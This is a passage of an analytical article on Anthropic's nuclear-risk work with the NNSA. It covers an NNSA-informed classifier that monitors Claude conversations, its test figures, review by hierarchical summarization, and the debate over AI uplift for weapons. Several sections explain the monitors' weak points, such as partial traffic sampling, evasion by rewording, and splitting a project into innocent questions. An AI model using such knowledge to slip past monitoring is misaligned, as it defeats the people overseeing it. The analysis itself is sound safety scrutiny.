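The change makes the role of a nuclear result less clear. Under the earlier wording, a model that could significantly help an amateur make a nuclear weapon would have met the CBRN threshold and needed ASL-3 safeguards. The Risk Report describes ASL-3 as the protection for models that could give meaningful uplift "on priority threat models", and nuclear weapons are not a priority threat model. If the NNSA told Anthropic that a new Claude model gave serious help with bomb design but was harmless in the four listed categories, this definition would not require ASL-3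 safeguards, though Anthropic would surely want to respond. The case may never arise in practice, because Anthropic's strongest models already have ASL-3 safeguards for biological risks. Those safeguards would still do little against nuclear misuse unless part of them was designed for it.

Anthropic also changed the names of its thresholds. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) now describes a CB-1 threshold, which a model meets if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. The wording is nearly the same as that of the old ASL-3 threshold, but without the radiological and nuclear parts. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still used the older term "CBRN" in a heading in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed Opus 4.6.

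The table sets the four system cards beside the summaries for Anthropic's newest models.

| Model | Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote on nuclear risk | NNSA named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | System card | No tests of its own; NNSA results unpublished; only "high-level metrics and guidance" received | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | System card | Almost identical paragraph | Yes |
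| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | System card | Almost identical paragraph, with a link to the classifier announcement | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | System card | Almost identical paragraph, with the same link | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Summary | Nothing; the weapons discussed are chemical and biological | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Summary | Nothing; the weapons discussed are chemical and biological | No |
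| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Summary | Nothing; the weapons discussed are chemical and biological | No |

System cards and summaries are not strictly comparable, because a card can run to more than 200 pages while a summary gives selected results in a few pages and refers readers to the card for the rest. An omission from a summary is therefore poor evidence that the NNSA stopped testing Claude, or that Anthropic stopped reporting the partnership in its full cards. It is better evidence of which weapons risks Anthropic now bases its safeguards on. For Opus 5.5, its strongest general release, Anthropic chose protections based on how much the model could help with known and new chemical and biological weapons, and restricted some legitimate biology research that could be put to harmful use. It mentioned no equivalent assessment or restriction for nuclear weapons.

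## August 2025: a classifier built from the testers' risk indicators

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the NNSA and the national laboratories. The classifier is an AI system that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or benign. It is meant to pick out the few people who may be trying to develop a nuclear weapon from the many who ask about reactors, radiotherapy or arms control. Anthropic compared it to the spam filter in an email inbox. The classifier is the most detailed public result of the secret testing and the only part of the partnership for which Anthropic has published numbers.

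### From secret tests to a list Anthropic could read

NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in the secure environment for a year before the joint work on safeguards began. The agency used those tests to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. They generated hundreds of concerning and benign test prompts, ran them through the classifier, and sent the results to the NNSA. The agency checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct label for each prompt. Anthropic refined the classifier based on this feedback, and the two sides repeated the process.

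The list of risk indicators allowed knowledge to leave the secure environment. The NNSA could write it at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see because signs that someone is looking for a secret can be described without revealing the secret. Anthropic also had to use the list on the commercial systems that run Claude, so it is very unlikely to contain weapons secrets.

Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published the indicators. Even if the list is unclassified, there is a good reason to withhold it, since anyone who knew the indicators could word their questions to avoid them. But outsiders cannot tell how long or specific the list is, and they have to trust the NNSA that it is a good one.

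Writing the list for uncleared readers may also have weakened it. If some sign of a serious weapons effort is classified, the NNSA would have had to leave it out or replace it with something vaguer. The classifier could then perform worst on the best-informed users, whom the NNSA would most want to find.

Anthropic has not explained how the classifier works internally. It could be a language model that reads the list as instructions, or a smaller model that learned from labelled examples. Either way, it produces scores, and somebody has to choose the score at which it flags a conversation. Lowering this cut-off catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more harmless ones. Anthropic's published figures are for one cut-off.

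### Why Anthropic invented its test prompts

The obvious way to test such a classifier is to run it on real conversations that experts have already sorted, but neither organisation could provide them. The NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic called these limits on sharing the hardest part of the project.

Anthropic and the NNSA got around both problems by using synthetic prompts, which were written for the test. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate the rest. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 and cites a company spokesperson, who said real conversations weren't used for privacy reasons. Real conversations would probably have been a poor source anyway, because so few concern nuclear weapons development that Anthropic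 might have struggled to find 200.

Prompts generated from the same examples tend to resemble one another, so 300 of them may test the classifier less thoroughly than questions from 300 different people would. Anthropic did not say how many examples the NNSA supplied. The prompts were also fairly easy to sort. Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic data consisted of clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising".

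If Anthropic reused the same prompts each time it refined and retested the classifier, the final score would partly reflect how closely the classifier had been fitted to those prompts. Developers usually avoid this by reserving unseen examples for the last test, but Anthropic did not say whether it had done so. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the company used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, which would be harmless if they were different prompts.

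The NNSA's check is the strongest part of the design because the agency's experts could catch a wrong label as well as a wrong score.

### What the test figures show

The classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic gave only the overall figure, rounded to 96%, and most of the press repeated that.

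Axios first reported that the tool had labelled 5.2% of benign conversations as harmful, and later corrected this to say that it had labelled 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign. Flagging a benign conversation can wrongly put a student under suspicion, while missing a harmful one can let a would-be bomb-maker go unnoticed.

Anthropic did not say in its post how many of the prompts were harmful, but the three percentages imply it. There were no false positives, so every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. The misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful. For a set of 300, the results would look roughly like this:

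| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| All prompts | 208 | 92 | 300 |

The true numbers must be slightly different, because no whole numbers adding up to exactly 300 produce all three percentages. The smallest total above 300 that works is 312 prompts, with 12 misses. This is consistent with FedScoop's "more than 300" and changes none of the conclusions.

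The 96.2% figure depends heavily on the mix of prompts. With the same detection rate and no false positives, the classifier would have scored 97.4% on a set that was half harmful and 99.5% on one that was a tenth harmful. In real traffic, where almost every conversation is harmless, a program that never flagged anything would be more than 99.9% accurate. The overall accuracy made the headlines, but it is therefore the least useful of the three figures.

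The detection rate, 94.8%, is more informative. With about 219 harmful prompts, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97%. That is a good result for a first version, at least on clear examples. A way of asking that gets past the classifier once will probably do so again, so someone who asks two dangerous questions probably has more than a 0.3% chance of getting both past it. The 0.3% figure (5.2% of 5.2%) would hold only if the misses were independent.

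The zero false positives are limited evidence because the test included only about 81 benign prompts. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of all benign nuclear questions, the chance that it flags none of 81 is (1 − *f*)⁸¹, which is about 5% when *f* is 3.7%. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives the same limit: after *n* trials with no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, and 3/81 is 3.7%. The result is therefore consistent with a perfect classifier, but also with one that wrongly flags about one benign nuclear question in 27. Even this limit assumes that the 81 prompts were a fair sample of what people ask, and the real questions were harder.

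Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The test was too small to support so strong a claim, and Anthropic reported some false flags from live traffic in the same post.

### Rare conversations and false alarms

Even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can flag mostly harmless conversations if concerning ones are very rare. For example, if 10 in a million conversations were concerning, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations along with 9 or 10 concerning ones. Only about one in a thousand flagged conversations would be a real problem. These numbers are invented, as Anthropic has not published real ones.

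To reduce false flags to about one for each true flag, the classifier would have to flag no more than one in 100,000 harmless conversations. By the rule of three, Anthropic would have to test it on about 300,000 harmless conversations without a false flag to demonstrate this rate. That is more than NNSA experts could check by hand.

The problem is surely smaller than this example suggests, because the 81 benign prompts appear to have been about nuclear subjects, while most people ask Claude about other things. A nuclear classifier should almost never flag a request for a recipe or a computer program. If only 1,000 of the million conversations concerned nuclear matters, and the classifier made mistakes only among those, a 1% rate would produce about 10 false flags and a 3.7% rate about 37. A small team could read all of them. The classifier's usefulness therefore depends on how rarely it flags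 ordinary conversations, which the published test did not measure.

Anthropic has run the classifier on real traffic and could measure this fairly easily by counting the flags, but it has not published a count.

### The classifier on live conversations

Anthropic had deployed the classifier before announcing it, as "an experimental addition" to its safeguards. The classifier monitored an undisclosed percentage of Claude traffic.

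The chance of flagging someone depends heavily on the share of conversations checked. If the classifier checks a random 10% of conversations (again an invented figure) and catches 94.8% of the concerning ones it checks, someone who asks a single dangerous question has less than a one in ten chance of being flagged. Someone who holds 20 such conversations has about an 86% chance of at least one flag. Checking a sample is a reasonable way to find persistent users and to learn how a new tool behaves, but it is a weak defence against someone who needs only one answer. Anthropic's other safeguards, including Claude's training to refuse, would still apply to the conversations the classifier did not check.

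In live use, the classifier soon wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic wrote that this happened when "recent events in the Middle East" renewed attention to nuclear weapons. It did not name the events, but it presumably meant the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. If so, the classifier was running within about two months of the end of the year-long red-teaming.

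The episode shows a weakness in judging conversations one at a time. A question about how soon a country could build a bomb might look worrying on its own, but it looks like an interest in current affairs when the same person has also asked about air strikes, oil prices and ceasefire talks.

Anthropic caught these mistakes with hierarchical summarization, a method it had developed for another purpose. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (February 2025), described how the company used the method to watch for abuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. For example, one click on a website button is harmless, but thousands of clicks may be a scheme to defraud advertisers, which a classifier that looks at one click at a time would miss.

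The method has two stages. First, a language model summarises each exchange, which may be as long as a book, in a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The summary records what the user seemed to want and whether anything happened in the real world as a result. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single request, so in the second stage the model reads them together, usually one user's at a time, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report sorts the behaviour into tiers of harm and cites supporting exchanges. A human reviewer reads the report and, if it seems to show a violation, checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

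This works only if the summaries are reliable. Anthropic's staff compared a sample of summaries of computer use with the original exchanges and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. Sumers and colleagues wrote that they were extending the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but Anthropic has not published a similar check for nuclear conversations, where a summary might leave out a technical detail that would worry a specialist.

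For the nuclear classifier, the summarizer reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly identified the Middle East ones as harmless. A second check like this can discard many false positives before a person has to look at them. But if the summarizer receives only flagged conversations, it can't catch what the classifier misses, which may include a weapons project that a patient user has split into innocent-looking questions. Hierarchical summarization is well suited to finding such patterns when it reads all of a user's conversations, and Anthropic may use it that way too.

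In one example Anthropic gave, the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of the company's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude as part of their routine work and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than a planned demonstration, because the red-teamers could not have adjusted their prompts to suit the classifier. But they were also not trying to evade it, as a careful bomb-maker would. Anthropic did not say how many prompts they tried or whether the classifier missed any.

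Anthropic claimed true positives in live traffic, but the only ones it described came from its own staff. TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* goes further, reporting that Anthropic said the classifier was already catching real attempts at misuse.

### Monitoring and blocking

TechRadar also wrote that the tool "detects and blocks" attempts to get a weapon design. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reports that the tool can block concerning conversations and gives building nuclear reactors as an example, which is almost exactly the kind of topic the classifier is supposed to let through. Salem's *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (2025), published in a nuclear trade publication, likewise reports that Anthropic was developing a way to block such conversations.

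Anthropic wrote that it was building tools to monitor for risk and that the classifier identified concerning conversations. It did not claim that a flag stops Claude from answering. Readers could understandably assume that it does, because Anthropic also wrote that the classifier worked in real time and warned about AI systems that refuse legitimate coursework. Blocking an answer does require a classifier that works in real time, but such a classifier may only record flags.

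Anthropic's handling of the Middle East conversations also suggests that the classifier is used for monitoring rather than blocking, since reviewing several flagged conversations together happens too late to stop the first one. Claude's training normally makes it refuse a request to design a bomb, and the classifier's task is to alert Anthropic to the attempt.

Anthropic then decides how to respond. Sumers and colleagues mention warnings and bans as responses to confirmed abuse. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, but this total covers all kinds of violations and does not show how many, if any, involved nuclear weapons.

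Anthropic does use classifiers to block answers on other subjects. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page for users of two of its most capable 2026 models, explains that automated checks run on every request. If a check finds a request too risky, the system normally passes it to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. If the user has turned off switching, the conversation pauses instead. In a post on improving the biology checks, Anthropic explained that the fallback model cannot give a malicious user as much help.

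Blocking can disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic describes the checks on these models as intentionally broad and advises professional biologists not to rely on the models for their research. When a monitoring tool produces a false positive, an Anthropic reviewer spends some time on it and the user loses some privacy, but the user still gets an answer. The company can therefore accept more false positives from a monitor than from a block, if it has enough people to review them.

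The reasons the help page lists for a switch are offensive hacking techniques, much of biology, attempts to copy the model, and some work on building other AI models. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. The page gives no evidence that the 2025 classifier has become a block. A nuclear block could still exist, since the page covers only one kind of safeguard on particular models.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed real-time classifier guards and offline monitoring as separate protections against chemical and biological weapons. It said it tests the guards with red-teaming and bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find a way around them. Anthropic has not published a comparable test of the nuclear classifier, in which people who know about the classifier try to get past it.

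### After August 2025

Anthropic called its test results preliminary, but it does not appear to have published any later ones. It has not announced whether the classifier is still experimental or what share of traffic it now covers. The August figures were still the main public evidence in October, when Gault (2025) asked in the headline of *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a WIRED article, whether the plan would work. By then, critics were questioning whether the danger was real.

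A classifier of this kind needs updating because people find new ways to phrase questions and news events create new kinds of harmless conversation. Anthropic can make many of the changes itself, for example by training the classifier to recognise discussions of current affairs. It would probably need the NNSA's help to add a new risk indicator or to check whether an unfamiliar technical question is dangerous.

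Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reported in July 2026 that the company was hiring analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm. Anthropic evidently still wanted people to work on nuclear misuse, even though it had dropped nuclear weapons from its list of priority risks in February.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The seven areas it covers include biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so it would probably have included a serious attempt to build a nuclear weapon with Claude. Most likely, the company found no such attempt that it considered serious, but it may have found one and told only the government,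 or the classifier may have missed one.

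## Late 2025: the dispute over whether the work addresses a real danger

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it published no evidence that Claude could help anyone build a nuclear weapon. It justified the work more generally, arguing that the same physics applies to reactors and bombs, so someone has to watch whether increasingly capable models can give users dangerous technical knowledge. On 20 October 2025 WIRED published Gault's article, in which specialists disagreed about whether this danger was real.

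The harshest critic was Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry. According to Gault, she regarded Anthropic's promise that Claude would not help build a bomb as both a magic trick and "security theater", meaning a measure that appears to protect people but does not.

Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, was more sympathetic and told WIRED that the concerns deserved to be taken seriously. He said that current models did not worry him much in most cases, but that nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years. He could imagine AI helping someone combine information from many published papers. He also wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risk it had in mind.

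### Old physics and scarce material

The basic physics of nuclear weapons is about 80 years old, and states have built them without chatbots, including North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006. On this view, a chatbot can't supply what a would-be bomb-maker mainly lacks, which is plutonium or highly enriched uranium and the engineering to turn it into a weapon.

Some AI developers agree. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* and its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), on a web research tool, both stress the physical steps of building a weapon. Nuclear material and the plants that produce it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. Elon Musk's company xAI wrote in its *Grok 4 model card* (2025) that it does not evaluate nuclear or radiological capabilities. It cited strong existing controls against proliferation when it rated its models as generally low-risk.

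Scarce material makes a nuclear attack unlikely, but technical help could still raise the chance of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining enough material and, if it succeeds, a 1 in 10 chance of making a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If a chatbot doubled the group's chance of making the weapon work, the overall chance would double too, to 1 in 5,000. The risk would still be small, but a government already worried about it would have reason to worry about the increase.

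Material is also a weaker barrier for some states than for terrorists. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that producing the material requires large plants or releases detectable emissions, while the final work on a weapon can happen in a small laboratory. Inspectors have therefore focused on the material. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced states that know how to produce it but have not built weapons. If one of them decided to build a bomb, knowledge of weapon design would matter more.

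Such states also have plenty of physicists, so they have the least need for a chatbot. An amateur has more to learn from Claude but is very unlikely to get the material. The most plausible danger seems to come from a government that has some material but few specialists, or from a well-funded group that has bought or stolen material.

The US government still classifies detailed weapon designs, presumably because it believes that secrecy slows down some people trying to build a weapon. This weakens the argument that the danger isn't real because the physics is old.

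### Whether Claude could know enough

Khlaaf's main technical objection is that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. She told WIRED that Anthropic's message depended on an "unsubstantiated assumption" that its models would develop nuclear capabilities without further training.

She is right about the public evidence. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to the point where its models might pose real risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, quotes this statement. The statement groups nuclear weapons with the other dangers and gives no separate evidence about them.

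The idea that a model can do only what its training data describes is harder to defend. Allison and Herzog argue that developers train their models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because those skills are commercially valuable. A model that automates spreadsheets or drug discovery may acquire, as a by-product, skills useful to a weapons designer. They also cite research in which models produced new proofs and algorithmic shortcuts. Weapons scientists worked out their secrets from physics and experiment, so a sufficiently capable model might work out some of them too. Allison and Herzog concede that models' expertise is often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's.

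In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. His case supports both sides of the dispute. He managed without AI, so a chatbot may add little. But the government evidently thought that combining public facts in the right way could be dangerous, and language models are good at combining facts.

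Khlaaf's conclusion about the classifier also goes too far. Someone who spends weeks asking Claude for a bomb design is worth noticing even if Claude has no useful answers. But the classifier would then mainly help the authorities find suspects, whereas Anthropic justified the work mainly by pointing to the knowledge Claude might give users.

Her argument weakens any reassurance from the NNSA's tests. If the testers found that Claude gave no serious help, they may have searched thoroughly, or there may have been little in the model to find. A later model with better scientific reasoning could give a different result, so a clean result for one model should not reassure anyone for long.

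Anthropic replied to WIRED that much of its safety work consists of building safeguards before risks arrive, and that the classifier was an example. Wendin Smith of the NNSA did not describe how a chatbot might help someone build a bomb. She told the magazine that AI had profoundly changed national security, and that her agency's expertise put it in a unique position to help deploy tools against nuclear and radiological risks.

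The project's history supports Anthropic's reply. The NNSA tested Claude for a year before the two sides began to build the classifier. If they had waited for a clearly dangerous model, the public could have been using it for a year or more before a safeguard was ready. But a company can justify almost any precaution by pointing to future models. Anthropic's case would be stronger if it had published which kinds of test results would indicate that the danger was getting closer.

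### Published tests of what models know

OpenAI has published the most detailed scores on nuclear knowledge. By February 2025, its deep research tool had the best scores on the two multiple-choice tests that OpenAI had given to o1, with 77% on the general test and 74% on the harder one. GPT-4.5 scored nine percentage points higher than the older GPT-4o on the harder test.

The models can clearly answer many questions about nuclear engineering, but their scores are difficult to interpret. The difference between the 70% that OpenAI reported for o1 and the 74% for deep research is three or four of the 87 questions, which could easily be luck. OpenAI compared its models with PhD scientists on several biology tests but described no such comparison for the nuclear ones, so a reader cannot tell whether a good student or only a specialist would score 74%. Multiple-choice questions also include the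 right answer among the options, while someone working on a real project has to find it without such a list.

Google chose a different method for its Gemini 2.5 models. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), an outside group asked single questions across all the steps of a nuclear or radiological attack, then held longer conversations on the riskiest topics. The testers found that the answers were accurate but lacked enough technical detail to act on. They did not measure whether the models helped more than a search engine would.

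These studies concern technical knowledge. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) studies a separate problem, the advice models give on nuclear policy, including whether to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

### A trial of uplift

In July 2026 Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consulting firm Nemesys Insights published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which reports a controlled trial covering all four kinds of CBRN weapon. They recruited non-experts to write attack plans and counted 527 participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. The trial used an unnamed model that had not yet been released. It was evidently Amazon's, since the company later changed the model's training.

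One group planned with internet search alone, and another used the model from the start. A third group planned with internet search on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts then marked the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

Gupta and colleagues set a strict standard for uplift. On at least one measure, the model had to improve both new and revised plans. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the marking scale.

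The table shows the main results. The estimated chance of success is the average estimate for plans made with the model from the more pessimistic of the two expert panels, technical and operational. The historical rate is the share of known plots in which the attackers used the weapon or, for nuclear weapons, the share of known thefts in which nobody recovered the material.

| Field | Uplift over internet search? | Model's help rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of success | Historical rate |
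|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

By definition, gathering and explaining public knowledge counts as uplift if it gets someone further than a search engine would in the same time. A good explanation does not guarantee this. The experts rated the model's help highly about as often in chemistry as in radiological work, but only the radiological plans met the standard for uplift. Whether an explanation makes a difference seems to depend on what other obstacles the person faces.

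The trial reveals much less about bomb design than its title suggests. Participants in the nuclear group played a black-market smuggler with $75,000, who had to obtain enough material for one weapon and move it across a border. They did not have to design or build anything. Gupta and colleagues drew on real cases for this task and considered the illicit acquisition and smuggling of material the main nuclear risk. That view is reasonable, but it led them to test for uplift in smuggling, where they found none, and not for the help that the NNSA presumably worries about most.

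The strict standard could also hide smaller effects. In chemistry, the model improved some operational parts of existing plans, but this did not count as uplift because new plans did not improve in the same way. The historical rates are rough too. The nuclear rate comes from 23 known thefts, and the authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. Undiscovered thefts would not be in the data. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so all the success rates are experts' guesses.

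Even so, the trial is a good reason to test a model when there is little reason to expect a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have concentrated on biology, but in this study biology raised the least concern and radiological weapons the most. Amazon then added training data to address the radiological uplift and updated its content filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded their limits. Without a separate radiological test, Amazon would probably have missed the problem.

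A test that finds nothing is also somewhat useful, because the developer can use it to decide where not to spend effort and as a baseline for the next model. It is much less useful if outsiders treat the result as permanent proof of safety.

### The arms-control case for concern

Allison and Herzog give the fullest academic argument that language models could help nuclear weapons spread. They worry mainly about states that try to build a bomb in secret. Such a project needs tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. Allison and Herzog think AI could replace some of it by guiding less experienced staff through the work. AI could also help inspectors, for example by searching satellite images, but governments tend to improve detection only after a crisis, while companies improve their models all the time.

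Allison and Herzog illustrate this with a simulation. It gives would-be proliferators a concealment score, P, which starts at 20, and inspectors a detection score, D, which starts at 50. Each year, the chance that a secret project escapes detection depends on the gap, P − D. Over ten years, D rises in two small steps, while P rises quickly and then levels off. If P initially doubles every three years, the simulation gives a 16% chance that at least one secret weapons project escapes detection within the decade. The chance is 23% if P initially doubles about every two years and 33% if it doubles every seven months. If states also become bolder as detection falls behind, the last figure rises to 76%.

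The percentages depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. It assumes that states make 0.05 attempts a year, or half an attempt per decade, and that inspectors always have at least a 10% chance of catching one. Unless states make attempts more often, the expected number of undetected attempts per decade therefore cannot exceed 0.45, however good AI becomes. The fastest growth rate gives 0.40, close to that limit.

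The growth rates also come from other fields, such as 3D printing, computer chips and general progress in AI. None of them measures how much a chatbot helps people build or hide a bomb, so the simulation assumes what Khlaaf disputes. Allison and Herzog say the simulation is a way to structure the problem, not a forecast. It is useful for comparing policies. In the simulation, large early investments in detection almost eliminate the risk if AI improves slowly, but hardly reduce it if AI improves very fast.

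Allison and Herzog also discuss a more optimistic argument by another scholar, Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Complex equipment, missing tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed earlier programmes, and AI may not change this. Allison and Herzog reply that chatbots are already common in ordinary work, so most states have people who know how to use them. That is probably true, but being able to use a chatbot does not mean being able to machine plutonium. The disagreement is mainly about how much practical skill people can learn from a model's text, which multiple-choice tests measure poorly.

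### What the public is asked to trust

The NNSA's results are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the danger justifies the safeguards. The announcement of a nuclear classifier may convince some people that chatbots can already design bombs and others that Anthropic has solved the problem, though neither group has evidence. Stephenson told WIRED that classification requires a lot of trust in the people who decide what goes into such a classifier.

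The NNSA has good reasons to keep its questions and Claude's answers secret, but those reasons do not obviously apply to a general verdict. Google published its outside testers' conclusion in one sentence, and that sentence does not help anyone build a bomb. The NNSA could publish something similar about each model it tests.

Publishing a bad verdict could direct would-be bomb-makers to the most useful model. If the NNSA published only good verdicts, its silence about a model would reveal a bad one. A partial solution may be to follow Amazon, whose researchers reported the radiological uplift together with the fix and the repeat test. The agency could likewise delay each verdict until the developer has had time to respond.

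### What a private company gains

Khlaaf also objects to the partnership itself. AI companies always want more training data, and she worries that the government's enthusiasm for AI could give largely unregulated firms access to sensitive nuclear expertise and data that they could not get elsewhere.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic has gained such data from the NNSA's tests. Anthropic says the agency sends back only high-level metrics and guidance. The company did receive the risk indicators, which draw on government expertise, but a list of warning signs would do little to teach a model to design weapons.

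Her concern is more convincing when applied to less direct benefits. Anthropic can tell customers and politicians that the country's nuclear weapons experts test its models, without having to publish the results. Its staff also get to know officials who may later buy its products or write rules for the industry. These benefits give Anthropic a reason to describe the danger as serious and its own response as effective, though they don't mean that the tests are unnecessary.

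Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents a BBC programme on AI, raised a related objection in 2026, when Anthropic was looking for an expert on chemical weapons and explosives who also knew about dirty bombs, to help prevent catastrophic misuse of its products. In a BBC story, retold in Romanian in Antena 3's *Anunțuri de angajare de la OpenAI și Anthropic provoacă îngrijorare*, Hare asked whether it was ever safe to let AI systems handle sensitive information about such weapons and pointed out that no treaty or other regulation covers this kind of work. Anthropic told the BBC that the job resembled others it had already created in sensitive fields.

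A company can hire a weapons expert to write tests without training its model on what the expert knows. But the tests and answers have to be stored somewhere, and someone might try to steal them. The arrangement with the NNSA reduces this risk for nuclear weapons by keeping the most dangerous material with the government. American law also restricts nuclear weapons information more tightly than Hare's remark suggests, although the law long predates chatbots.

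### What evidence would decide the matter

The NNSA may already have the best evidence on Khlaaf's main objection. According to Anthropic, the agency has tested successive Claude models. If it gave each model the same classified questions, it can check whether scores rose as Claude improved at general science. A clear rise without any training on nuclear secrets would count strongly against her view, while flat scores would support it. The agency could publish the direction of the trend without revealing any questions or answers.

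A trend in scores would not show whether the knowledge helps anyone. To find out, the NNSA would need a trial like Amazon's, but on weapon design instead of smuggling, and with participants who have clearances, because their plans might contain secrets. The trial should include people with some technical training as well as beginners, because a beginner may be unable to use even a perfect answer. It would also need a version of Claude without its usual refusals. If such a trial found no uplift, that would be much stronger evidence than a year in which experts questioned Claude and found nothing alarming.

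Real cases of misuse would be the most persuasive evidence, and some now exist for biology. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the company stopped people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic has not described a comparable nuclear case, but serious attempts to build a nuclear weapon are so rare that several years without such a case would be normal even if Claude could help.

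## 2026: the federal ban on Anthropic and its effect on the testing

The NNSA must keep testing new models to find out whether Claude is getting better at weapons questions. In early March 2026, it told Anthropic to stop work because of a dispute over the military's use of Claude, which had no visible connection to the nuclear testing. A federal court later ruled against the Department of Energy, but neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has announced whether the testing resumed.

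### The quarrel over military use

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. Anthropic explained in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it had never tested Claude for these uses, did not trust it to control lethal weapons, and feared that AI surveillance had advanced faster than the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that the military must have unrestricted access to Claude for every lawful purpose and that no supplier may veto its operations.

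On 27 February 2026, about an hour before a deadline Hegseth had set, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He allowed agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. Hegseth then said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert sensitive government systems. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws.

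Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, relays a Washington Post account in which the two sides of the dispute argued over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The NNSA was studying a different question: whether Claude could help somebody else build a nuclear weapon.

### "Pause work" and "stop-work"

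In a statement published on 6 March, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem's publication, the Exchange Monitor, that the DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", as Trump had directed. The rest of the statement was a general commitment to technology that serves the public interest and protects national security, and it did not mention the red-teaming.

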